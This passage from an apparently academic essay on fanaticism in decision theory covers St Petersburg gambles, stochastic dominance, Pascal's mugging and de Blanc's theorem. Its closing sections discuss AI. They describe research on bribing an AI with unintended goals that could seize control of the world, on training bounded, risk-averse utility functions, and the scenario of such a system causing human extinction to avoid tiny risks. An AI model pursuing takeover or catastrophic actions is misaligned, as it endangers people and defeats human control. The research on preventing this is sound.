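Fanatics have to give up plausible principles too. The argument for this starts with the St Petersburg game, in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds a dollar to the expected payment (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, and so on), so the expected payment is infinite although every actual payment is finite. A player who cares less and less about extra dollars can put a finite price on this game. But fanaticism alone is enough to construct another version that this answer doesn't resolve.

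### A gamble better than each of its prizes

Let the first prize, x₁, be one happy life. Fanaticism implies that some second prize, x₂, is so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for certain. It also implies that a 1/8 chance of some third prize, x₃, is better than x₂ for certain, and so on without end. For someone who maximizes the expected number of happy lives, the first four prizes could be 1, 5, 41 and 657 lives. The gamble pays xₙ if the coin first lands heads on the nth flip, which has probability 1/2ⁿ.

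The gamble is better than any prize it can pay. For example, a 1/16 chance of 657 lives and nothing otherwise is better than 41 lives for certain, and the gamble is better still because it offers the same chance of 657 lives plus some prize in every other case. The same reasoning works for every other prize.

Suppose there are two such gambles, on separate coins. Red pays x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, while Blue pays one prize higher each time, x₂, x₃, x₄ and so on. Two principles imply opposite rankings of these gambles.

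- A stochastically dominant prospect is better. Blue is at least as likely as Red to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some, so Blue is better.
- A prospect that is better than every possible outcome of its rival is better than the rival. Red is better than every prize Blue can pay, so Red is better.

A fanatic must therefore reject one of them. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, derives stochastic dominance from two simpler ideas. The first is that prospects that give the same outcomes the same probabilities are equally good. The second is that a prospect that is sure to turn out better is better. He writes of the second, "if dominance reasoning is wrong, then I don't want to be right."

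Rejecting the other principle has a practical drawback, which Tarsney (2026) illustrates in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* with a sequence of choices. A fanatic can choose High or Low, two gambles on the same coin flip, and High gives a better prize than Low however the coin lands. If she chooses High, she will see her prize and then be offered a swap for a fresh gamble like Red. She will accept, because the fresh gamble is better than any prize she could have won. Since she can foresee this, her real choice is between Low and the fresh gamble. The prizes are set so that Low dominates the fresh gamble, so she takes Low. She is then certain to end up with less than if she had chosen High and kept her prize.

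She could avoid the loss by resolving at the start to keep the prize, but she would then have to act against her own later preference. Tarsney thinks a fanatic does better to accept that rational people can't always avoid such losses when there are infinitely many possibilities. That reply is tolerable for someone already convinced by the arguments for fanaticism, but it weakens fanatics' objection when the timid restrict a plausible principle. Fanatics also can't dismiss the problem on the grounds that no casino could run the game, because, as Russell points out, there are infinitely many live possibilities for what our universe is like, some of them extremely good.

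### Infinite payoffs

The reasoning that supported positronium research in Dyson's Wager also supports choosing any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, over any finite good, however large.

Suppose humanity can either build a utopia that will last a billion years or spend everything on research into creating infinitely many happy lives. The research has one chance in 10^100 of succeeding, and if it fails there will be no utopia and nothing else of value. A fanatic has to choose the research, and would still have to if the utopia were better but still finite, or if new evidence showed that the research was a trillion times less likely to succeed. Almost any plan might slightly change the chance of an infinitely good outcome, so it is hard to see when ordinary goods would ever decide what a fanatic should do.

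Maximizing expected value is also a poor guide to choosing between gambles with a chance of an infinite payoff. Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, notes that a tiny chance of an infinite payoff and a large chance of the same payoff both have infinite expected value, so the rule treats them as equivalent. Stochastic dominance at least favours the larger chance.

### Russell's reply to the Indology objection

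Wilkinson's Indology objection, an argument about the Indus Valley, relies on a principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection. Under this principle, if one prospect would not be better than another after you learned the answer to some question, whatever that answer was, then it is not better now.

Once the blue coin's result is known, Blue is worth one of its prizes, and Red is better than any of them. Blue is therefore not better than Red given any result, so by Negative Reflection it is not better before the result is known. But Blue stochastically dominates Red, so by stochastic dominance it is better. Anyone who accepts both principles must therefore reject fanaticism, and Wilkinson's argument used both.

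Fanatics can fall back on a weaker principle that covers only finitely many possible discoveries. Russell proves that one such principle, combined with Background Independence and a few other assumptions, still implies fanaticism about either gains or losses. He doubts the weaker principle has much independent support, because the reasons for believing it are much the same as those for believing Negative Reflection.

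Russell also replies to Beckstead and Thomas's complaint that timidity makes choices depend on distant galaxies. The complaint seems to rest on Separability, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. Let W be a lottery that creates 2 happy lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Let X and Y each create one fewer life at every step: 1, 3, 7 and so on. W dominates both. An extra coin can be used to arrange the results as follows, where each cell lists the results for a first head on flip 1, 2, 3 and so on.

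| | Extra coin heads | Extra coin tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8, … | 2, 4, 8, … |
| X | 1, 1, 1, … | 3, 7, 15, … |
| Y | 3, 7, 15, … | 1, 1, 1, … |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16, … | 4, 8, 16, … |

By Separability, W here and another copy of W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But the two combinations create the same number of lives however the coins land. So if only the number of lives matters, anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must sometimes let what happens in distant galaxies affect a choice, whether or not she is a fanatic. This weakens the complaint against timidity but doesn't remove it, because a fanatic, unlike a timid person, can keep Separability for prospects with finitely many outcomes.

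### Stochastic dominance as the only rule

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney proposed that stochastic dominance is the only requirement on choice under risk. An option is rationally permissible if and only if no available option stochastically dominates it. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The heads ticket does better if the coin lands heads, but the tails ticket stochastically dominates it because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of winnings and a better chance of reaching some. The tickets have the same chance of paying at least $1, and only the tails ticket can pay $2.

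Stochastic dominance alone looks like far too weak a requirement. It doesn't require someone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten. Tarsney observes that standard expected utility theory doesn't require this either, because its axioms allow any degree of risk aversion about lives saved. He answers that people who care about the total value of the world never choose between such prospects in isolation, because they are also uncertain how much value the world contains apart from their choice. Once they add this background uncertainty to both options, one option often dominates the other. The option with the higher expected value will dominate if the background uncertainty is large enough and has the right shape.

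An example shows how far this goes. Option S adds 1 unit of value for certain. Option R adds v units with probability p and nothing otherwise. By the same reasoning as in the Egypt example, R dominates S if, at every level of total value,

p × (chance that the background falls short by at most v) ≥ (chance that it falls short by at most 1).

Let the background follow a Laplace distribution, which has a peak in the middle and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its scale, b, says how slowly it falls. The condition is hardest to meet at levels below the peak, and there it is the same at every level. R dominates S exactly when

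p ≥ (1 − e^(−1/b)) / (1 − e^(−v/b)).

With b = 1,000, the results are:

| Chance that R pays off | Payoff above which R has the higher expected value | Payoff at which R starts to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | about 2.001 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | about 105 |
| 1 in 500 | 500 | about 693 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 7,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | never |

For moderate odds, the rule agrees almost exactly with expected value. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 units still dominates S, but a 1-in-10,000 chance never does, even if the prize is infinite. This is because, for any total below the peak of the background distribution, about one in every thousand background outcomes that fall short of it does so by less than one unit. S makes up all of those shortfalls, and R pays off too rarely to match it. If the background distribution were ten times as wide, the limit would drop to about one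 in 10,000.

Below the limit, the rule permits either option. Russell calls this rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted", since the long shot is neither better nor worse than the sure thing. The rule also faces a mild form of the Indology objection. Someone who must take R while she is uncertain about the background is permitted to take S once she learns exactly what the background is, whatever it is.

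### What the result depends on

The background's tails must be heavy enough that the probability of extreme values falls no faster than exponentially. A normal distribution's tails are too thin. Far below its average, the probability falls so steeply that an outcome below a given level is almost certain to be within 1 unit of it, so R never dominates S for any p below 1. The outcomes that prevent dominance can be absurdly remote. With a standard deviation of 1,000, an R that offers a 1-in-100 chance of a vast payoff is at least as likely as S to reach any level down to about ten standard deviations below the average. The background has less than one chance in 10^22 of being lower than that. It is odd that such remote possibilities should decide whether a person may refuse a gamble under a theory designed to limit the influence of tiny probabilities.

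People who are unsure which distribution is right need only a small credence in one with exponential tails for their overall distribution to have exponential tails too, because the normal part becomes negligible far from the centre. A definite lower limit on the background is a harder problem. If the background can't be lower than some amount m, and might be within 1 unit of it, then S is certain to bring the total to at least m + 1 and R is not. R therefore can't dominate S, however high its probability of success, unless success is certain.

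The background must also be independent of the choice and of whether the long shot pays off. Suppose instead that R pays off only in worlds where the background is already positive. R then adds nothing to the chance of reaching zero or any lower level, while S does, so R doesn't dominate S. A long shot on humanity's far future could be correlated with the background in this way to some degree. If conditions in the universe allow civilizations to last a long time, our own survival is worth more, and there is probably also more value elsewhere.

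Finally, the agent has to care about the total value of the world. Someone who cares only about the difference her own action makes can ignore the background, which leaves S as a sure thing and R as a gamble. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Tarsney replies that we should ultimately care about how well things turn out, and about our own contribution only as part of that. Many people who give to charity would disagree, and his result doesn't apply to them.

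### Why anti-fanaticism leads to cycles

Tarsney argues that we can't consistently forbid the choices that fanaticism requires, because most real long shots involve small differences in probability, and the probabilities themselves can be ordinary. A voter's candidate may have a 50% chance of winning, and her vote raises that chance very slightly. Anyone who objects to giving up a sure good for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vast payoff should also object to giving it up to raise the chance of that payoff from 50% by one in a trillion.

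The general form of anti-fanaticism is therefore the view that, for some large enough improvement and some small enough probability, improving every possible outcome by that amount is always better than shifting that much probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The example below shows the problem. It treats one third as a small probability, sets the improvement at 1 unit, and has three equally likely states.

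| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Option B is A with 1 unit added in every state and then 3 units taken away in state 1. The anti-fanatic must prefer B to A, because she gains 1 unit in every state and gives up only a "small" chance of 3 units. Making the same change to B, but taking the 3 units from state 2, gives C, which she must prefer to B for the same reason. Changing C this way, with the 3 units taken from state 3, brings her back to A. She must therefore prefer A to C, so her preferences form a cycle. If her threshold for a small chance is one in a million, the same construction needs a million states and a million steps.

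The argument assumes only that any outcome can be improved, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that preferences shouldn't run in a circle. The last assumption is the easiest to give up, since a cycle of a million steps would rarely cause trouble in practice, but Tarsney still regards giving it up as a very serious drawback.

The two standard ways of avoiding fanaticism escape the cycle only because they don't go this far. Someone with bounded utility who thinks the future will probably be wonderful assigns almost no extra utility to saving one more life, so she may prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction. Someone who discounts the extreme ends of a prospect will weigh the difference between a probability of 50% and one slightly higher just as an expected-value maximizer does.

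### Permissivism and long shots in practice

Tarsney concludes that rationality allows a range of attitudes to long shots. A person may have any bounded utility function that assigns more utility to better outcomes. She may also have no settled preference between some long shots and sure things, as long as she doesn't plan a series of choices that leaves her with a dominated prospect. He considers full fanaticism irrational because of St Petersburg gambles and full anti-fanaticism irrational because it leads to cycles. His view gives up the common judgment that it is irrational to trade a utopia for one chance in 10^100 of something better. However, background uncertainty limits the range of attitudes that rationality allows.

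When the choice is between a sure good and a small chance of a vast payoff, Tarsney estimates that the long shot dominates once its probability exceeds roughly the size of the sure good divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. He applies this to a donor with $3,500, about what it costs to save one life through the best public health charities. On an optimistic estimate, spending $100 billion would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. On a pessimistic estimate, the reduction would be a few thousand times smaller. Tarsney also assumes that humanity, if it survives, has a one-in-a-hundred chance of achieving most of its potential. The donor's $3,500 would then buy a chance of between about 1.4 in a quadrillion and 3.5 in a trillion of securing an astronomically good future.

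His threshold lies between these two figures. He thinks the donation to reduce extinction risk very probably dominates, since even a 1% credence in the optimistic estimate would be enough. If so, anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and adds up value impartially should make that donation, whether or not she favors fanaticism.

The argument is weakest in its estimate of background uncertainty. Tarsney bases this estimate on the past welfare of animals as well as humans, and counts an average vertebrate as at least one ten-thousandth of a person. Nobody knows how many vertebrates have lived, or whether their lives were good or bad on balance, so the uncertainty is enormous. If only past humans counted, an uncertainty of about a billion lives would put the threshold near one in a billion, far above even the optimistic figure. Dominance would then require nothing of the donor unless she had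 some other large source of uncertainty, such as distant civilizations.

Even on Tarsney's own figures, stochastic dominance stops requiring us to maximize expected value when the probabilities are small enough. At any moment, there is a tiny chance that a person without symptoms is carrying a new pathogen that could end humanity. If the future is valuable enough, maximizing expected value could require her to give up restaurants and concerts and wear full protective equipment to work. But the chance that these precautions would save humanity is so small, compared with what she would sacrifice, that taking them doesn't stochastically dominate living normally. She may take them or not, however valuable the future is.

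## Pascal's mugging and the design of AI systems

A person can refuse an absurd gamble despite a clever argument for it, but a machine that always picks the option with the highest expected utility will accept unless its designers have built in a safeguard. Philosophers and AI researchers usually discuss this danger through a story called Pascal's mugging.

### A mugger without a gun

In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who stops Blaise Pascal in a dark alley and then realizes he has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to bring Pascal 100 livres the next day if Pascal gives him his wallet, which holds 10. Pascal refuses, but admits there may be a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would keep his word. The mugger then raises the offer to 20,000 livres, 2,000 times the wallet's value. Pascal sensibly refuses again, because he thinks he is much less likely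 to get 20,000 livres than 100.

The mugger now claims to have magical powers that can produce any finite amount of utility. Pascal's utility is unbounded and proportional to his number of happy days, and the 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. He puts the probability that the mugger has the powers at one in a quadrillion, and the probability that the mugger both has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 10^18 / 10^16 − 1 = 99 days, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

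In Pascal's wager, a chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs any finite sacrifice involved in believing in God. Critics can object that the argument relies on an infinite value. Bostrom's Pascal raises this objection too, but the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". Every quantity in the deal is finite, and the arithmetic is correct.

Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to give the same probability to every promise the mugger might make. He had been more careful with promises of money, lowering his credence as the promised amount grew. If he had given a promise of n happy days a credence below 1/n, no offer could have tempted him.

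### Short programs that name huge numbers

Two years earlier, in *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had named the problem and argued that some formal reasoners can't be careful in this way. He had in mind reasoners that use Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that treats each hypothesis as a computer program. Each extra bit in the shortest program that states a hypothesis halves the hypothesis's probability, but the time and memory the program would need have no effect on it.

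Short programs can name enormous numbers. Yudkowsky uses a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which each added arrow (written here as ^) stands for repeating the previous operation:

- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

Yudkowsky's mugger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Suppose it takes a trillion bits to state the hypothesis that he can do this. Its probability is then about a decimal point followed by 300 billion zeros and a 1. Even 3^3^3^3 victims would be more than enough to offset that tiny probability. Adding another arrow (^) to the threat takes only a few more bits, so the reasoner's credence can't fall fast enough to offset the growth in the number of victims.

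Commenters on the post objected that paying the mugger might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them. But this objection works only if the two possibilities are exactly equally likely. If their probabilities differ by even one part in a trillion trillion, that difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 still determines the decision, and the mugger's threat is at least slight evidence about which is more likely. Yudkowsky would rather doubt his grasp of rationality than pay. He worried that an AI running some approximation of Solomonoff induction would have no such reaction, because nothing in its code would mark the conclusion as absurd.

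### De Blanc's theorem

The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a related result. In his model, an agent feeds a number into an unknown environment and receives a number back. It has tried finitely many inputs so far. The theorem has three conditions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far.
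- Each of these has a positive probability, and some computable function sets a positive lower limit on how small those probabilities can be.
- Utility depends on the number the environment returns, and its absolute value is always at least that of some unbounded computable function.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of every untried input is undefined. The proof runs roughly as follows.

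1. List all programs in order. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n returns for the new input, leaving out programs that never finish. B grows so fast that no computable function stays above it for good.
2. For each n, build a hypothesis that fits all past results and on which the new input leads to a utility of at least B(n), positive or negative.
3. By the second condition, that hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/q(n), where q is computable.
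4. B(n) exceeds q(n) for infinitely many n. The sum that defines expected utility therefore has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so it never settles on a finite value.

A computable utility function must therefore be bounded to give every action a finite expected utility. This result goes further than the mugging's conclusion that the agent should pay. It implies that an agent with an unbounded computable utility function can't rank untried actions at all, even when nobody offers it anything like a St Petersburg gamble.

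A real machine can consider only finitely many hypotheses, so its expected value sums will always be finite. But its choice could still depend on when it stopped looking, because a slightly longer search might have found a hypothesis that outweighed all the earlier ones combined.

A follow-up by de Blanc (2009), *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, reaches a similar result for agents that choose between whole policies. He lists several ways to avoid this result, including using a smaller set of hypotheses or a utility function that no program can compute. He suggests that the simplest may be to bound utility.

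### Three ways to refuse the mugger

An upper bound on utility stops Bostrom's mugger. If Pascal's utility can't exceed that of a million happy days, a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of any reward is worth at most one ten-billionth of a happy day to him. Yudkowsky's mugger makes threats instead of promises, so stopping him also requires a lower bound. Bounded utility has the moral drawbacks described earlier, such as letting trivial harms outweigh vast benefits. But an engineer can give a machine a bounded utility function without claiming that value itself is bounded.

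Another way is to change the probabilities. Yudkowsky considered penalizing hypotheses that require a lot of computation, which would make it extremely improbable that a mugger could harm 3^^^^3 people. But the penalty would also favour the hypothesis that distant galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which would take much less computation than real galaxies. He called the penalty a hack that solves the problem and asked whether it was true.

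The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more principled penalty. If N people's lives depend on one person's choice, only one of those N people can be the one who decides, so anyone who thinks she might be that person should divide the probability by about N. This cancels the growth in the stakes, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. Under this leverage penalty, someone can still believe that the universe contains 3^^^3 people while doubting that she controls what happens to them. The penalty also avoids de Blanc's theorem, because it pushes some probabilities below every computable limit.

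In his 2013 essay "Pascal's Muggle", Yudkowsky objected that no evidence could overcome a penalty this large. Suppose the mugger performs one miracle after another, and an AI records them in a memory of n bits. Random noise would produce the same record with a probability of at least about 1/2^n, so the record can favour the mugger's story over noise by a factor of at most about 2^n. Even if the memory had one bit for each of the 10^80 atoms in the known universe, this factor would be smaller than a tower of five threes, so the AI would go on treating the miracles as noise whatever it saw.

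The penalty is easier to accept for less extreme numbers. About 100 bits of evidence can offset a penalty of one in 10^30, so someone with good ordinary evidence could still believe that her choices affect 10^30 future lives. For 3^^^3 lives, a defender of the penalty has to say that nobody could ever learn that they had so much influence, even if they did.

### Robots that weigh moral theories

The same difficulty arises for machines that average over moral theories. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to reach only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50% chance they are at home. The robot has 0.99 credence in a utilitarian theory that favours the left-hand room, where it would save two people on average. It has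 0.01 credence in a deontological theory that imposes a strict duty to help the person it can see.

| | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Under the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), the robot goes right. Szabo and colleagues call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options an agent starts with, adding theories with a total credence of at most k could determine the ranking. They prove that MEC is k-fanatical for every k, however small, and propose two replacements.

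The first replacement is a trimmed mean. For each option, the robot excludes the lowest-scoring theories, up to a total credence of k, and the highest-scoring theories, up to the same total, then averages the rest. With k = 0.1, the deontological theory is excluded and the robot goes left. This rule prevents theories from determining the ranking if their total credence is k or less, but not if it is higher. The second replacement ranks options by their credence-weighted median score and is not fanatical for any k.

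The median achieves this by ignoring stakes almost completely. If one theory has more than half the credence, no other theory affects the result, as Szabo and colleagues acknowledge. The median therefore gives the wrong answer in the earlier case of doing and allowing harm, as My Favourite Theory does. Szabo and colleagues expect moderate trimming to be the best compromise.

Trimming applies small-probability discounting to moral theories, and its results also depend on how one counts the theories. With k = 0.1, an extreme theory with 12% credence keeps its full weight, because removing it would exceed the 10% limit. If the designers split it into twelve slightly different versions with 1% credence each, the rule removes ten of them.

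The case for trimming is stronger if credence stands for public support, as it does in the robot example. Szabo and colleagues think people wouldn't trust a robot that let a theory with 1% support overrule one with 99%. But if 1% is the chance that a theory is true, ignoring the theory means ignoring a 1% chance of doing something terrible.

More recent work on aligning AI systems with human values still uses MEC. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) adjust a robot's credences to its circumstances. In one of their examples, a robot has too little computing power to predict whether a military blockade will last, so when it judges one of its options, its credence in utilitarianism falls from 0.6 to about 0.13. Szabo and Modgil say they have not addressed fanaticism. Their adjustments can't solve it alone, because the adjustments never reduce a credence to zero.

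### What language models say about gambles

Most current AI systems don't calculate expected utilities before they act, so whether they are fanatical is partly an empirical question. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, to state in a single dollar amount how much they would pay to play the St Petersburg game. They ran each question 10 times at temperature 0, which makes answers nearly repeatable, and 30 times at temperature 0.7, which adds randomness. They used each model's median answer.

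Most models bid a modest sum, as people do, with a median of $20 at temperature 0 and $10 at temperature 0.7. The researchers then tested three variations of the game. The first stopped after 20 flips, which reduces the expected payment to exactly $21. The second gave the player $10,000 and 100 rounds, so she could afford at most $100 a round. The third compared a player who has $100 with one who has $10,000.

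| Version of the game | Bid at the mathematical limit | Models at the limit, out of 28 (temperature 0 / 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Infinite | 3 / 2 |
| At most 20 flips | $21 | 25 / 26 |
| 100 rounds with $10,000 | $100 a round | 15 / 13 |
| $100 or $10,000 to spend | Nearly everything | 13 / 13 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models' caution resembles human caution only superficially. Telling a model to imagine it was human lowered some bids but left most response patterns unchanged.

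Their figures also show a more basic inconsistency. The original game stochastically dominates the 20-flip version, because it pays the same if heads comes up within 20 flips and more if it doesn't. Yet at temperature 0.7, at least 11 of the 28 models must have offered more for the worse game. No attitude to risk discussed so far allows this. Most likely, the models calculated an answer when the calculation was easy and otherwise gave a conventional one.

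The study is limited because the money was imaginary, the researchers switched off most models' extended reasoning, and they compared the answers with earlier research on people instead of testing people on the same questions. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that most frontier models switch abruptly from a gamble to a sure payment once the payment reaches a certain size. Neither result shows how an AI agent with a real budget would respond to a mugger.

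### Training AI systems to dislike long shots

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill want developers to shape such attitudes deliberately. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they consider an AI system that has ended up with goals its developers never intended and could try to seize control of the world. They propose paying it to cooperate. Suppose the system values resources in proportion to their amount, and thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and humans have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay. Humans would then have to offer it about 98% of everything it could seize.

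Thornley and MacAskill therefore propose training AI systems to have roughly the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is wealth in dollars. No amount of wealth takes utility above 1. A 50% chance of the whole universe is then worth at most 0.5, and the system cooperates for a payment x if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which holds once x is more than about $393. Spread over time, that comes to around ten cents a day.

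The ceiling is essential here. If utility were the square root of wealth, which is also risk-averse but has no upper limit, the system would still demand about 96% of the universe. With the ceiling, the system would also refuse Bostrom's mugger. Whether it had $10 or $10 million, it would never give up a dollar for less than about a 1% chance of a prize, however large. The only other attitude to risk that makes choices independent of existing wealth in this way is valuing resources in proportion to their amount.

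The ceiling doesn't protect the system against threats, because the function falls faster and faster as things get worse. At Pascal's odds of one in 10 quadrillion, the system would pay up to about $320 to avoid a possible loss of $4,000. In a similar example from Thornley and MacAskill, a system that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones gives up an almost certain chance of any number of blue ones to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. If it cared about human welfare in the same way, it might even try to cause human extinction to rule out a tiny chance of something worse.

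Thornley and MacAskill offer a partial answer. A system that expects to be able to spend its pay during a catastrophe can use the money to soften the catastrophe, and under this utility function that is worth almost as much as preventing it. If the system is 90% sure it could spend the money then, it will follow instructions that make a catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. If the initial risk is tiny, an instruction might multiply it by 1,000, and the system would need to be 99.9% sure to follow it. Thornley and MacAskill advise developers not to combine this utility function with the goal of maximizing welfare, and to aim for systems that follow instructions within firm rules.

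They agree that a system looks foolish if it prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. But they claim that such preferences are consistent enough for a sophisticated system to keep, and that they would make it safer. The proposal therefore doesn't conflict with arguments that ideal reasoners should be fanatical.

It is less clear whether training can produce these preferences. Developers can afford to train a system on small gambles, but its behavior matters most when the stakes are enormous. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. They trained it on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it choices with stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger, between a safe option, "Cooperate", and a risky one.

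Before training, the model cooperated 2.45% of the time. Training on sample answers raised this to around 65%, and the most successful method reached 67%. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to about 46%. Similar effects appeared in larger and smaller Qwen models and in models from Google and Meta. The caution also partly carried over from money to computing time and lives saved.

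Training with only a small amount of money at stake raised the share of cautious choices from 2% to 67%, a large change, but the model still took the risky option about a third of the time. A version trained to score other answers was much better at recognizing caution than the model was at choosing it, and rated risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in every comparison. In all these tests, the model only stated its choice in a written scenario, with no real resources to gain or chance to rebel.
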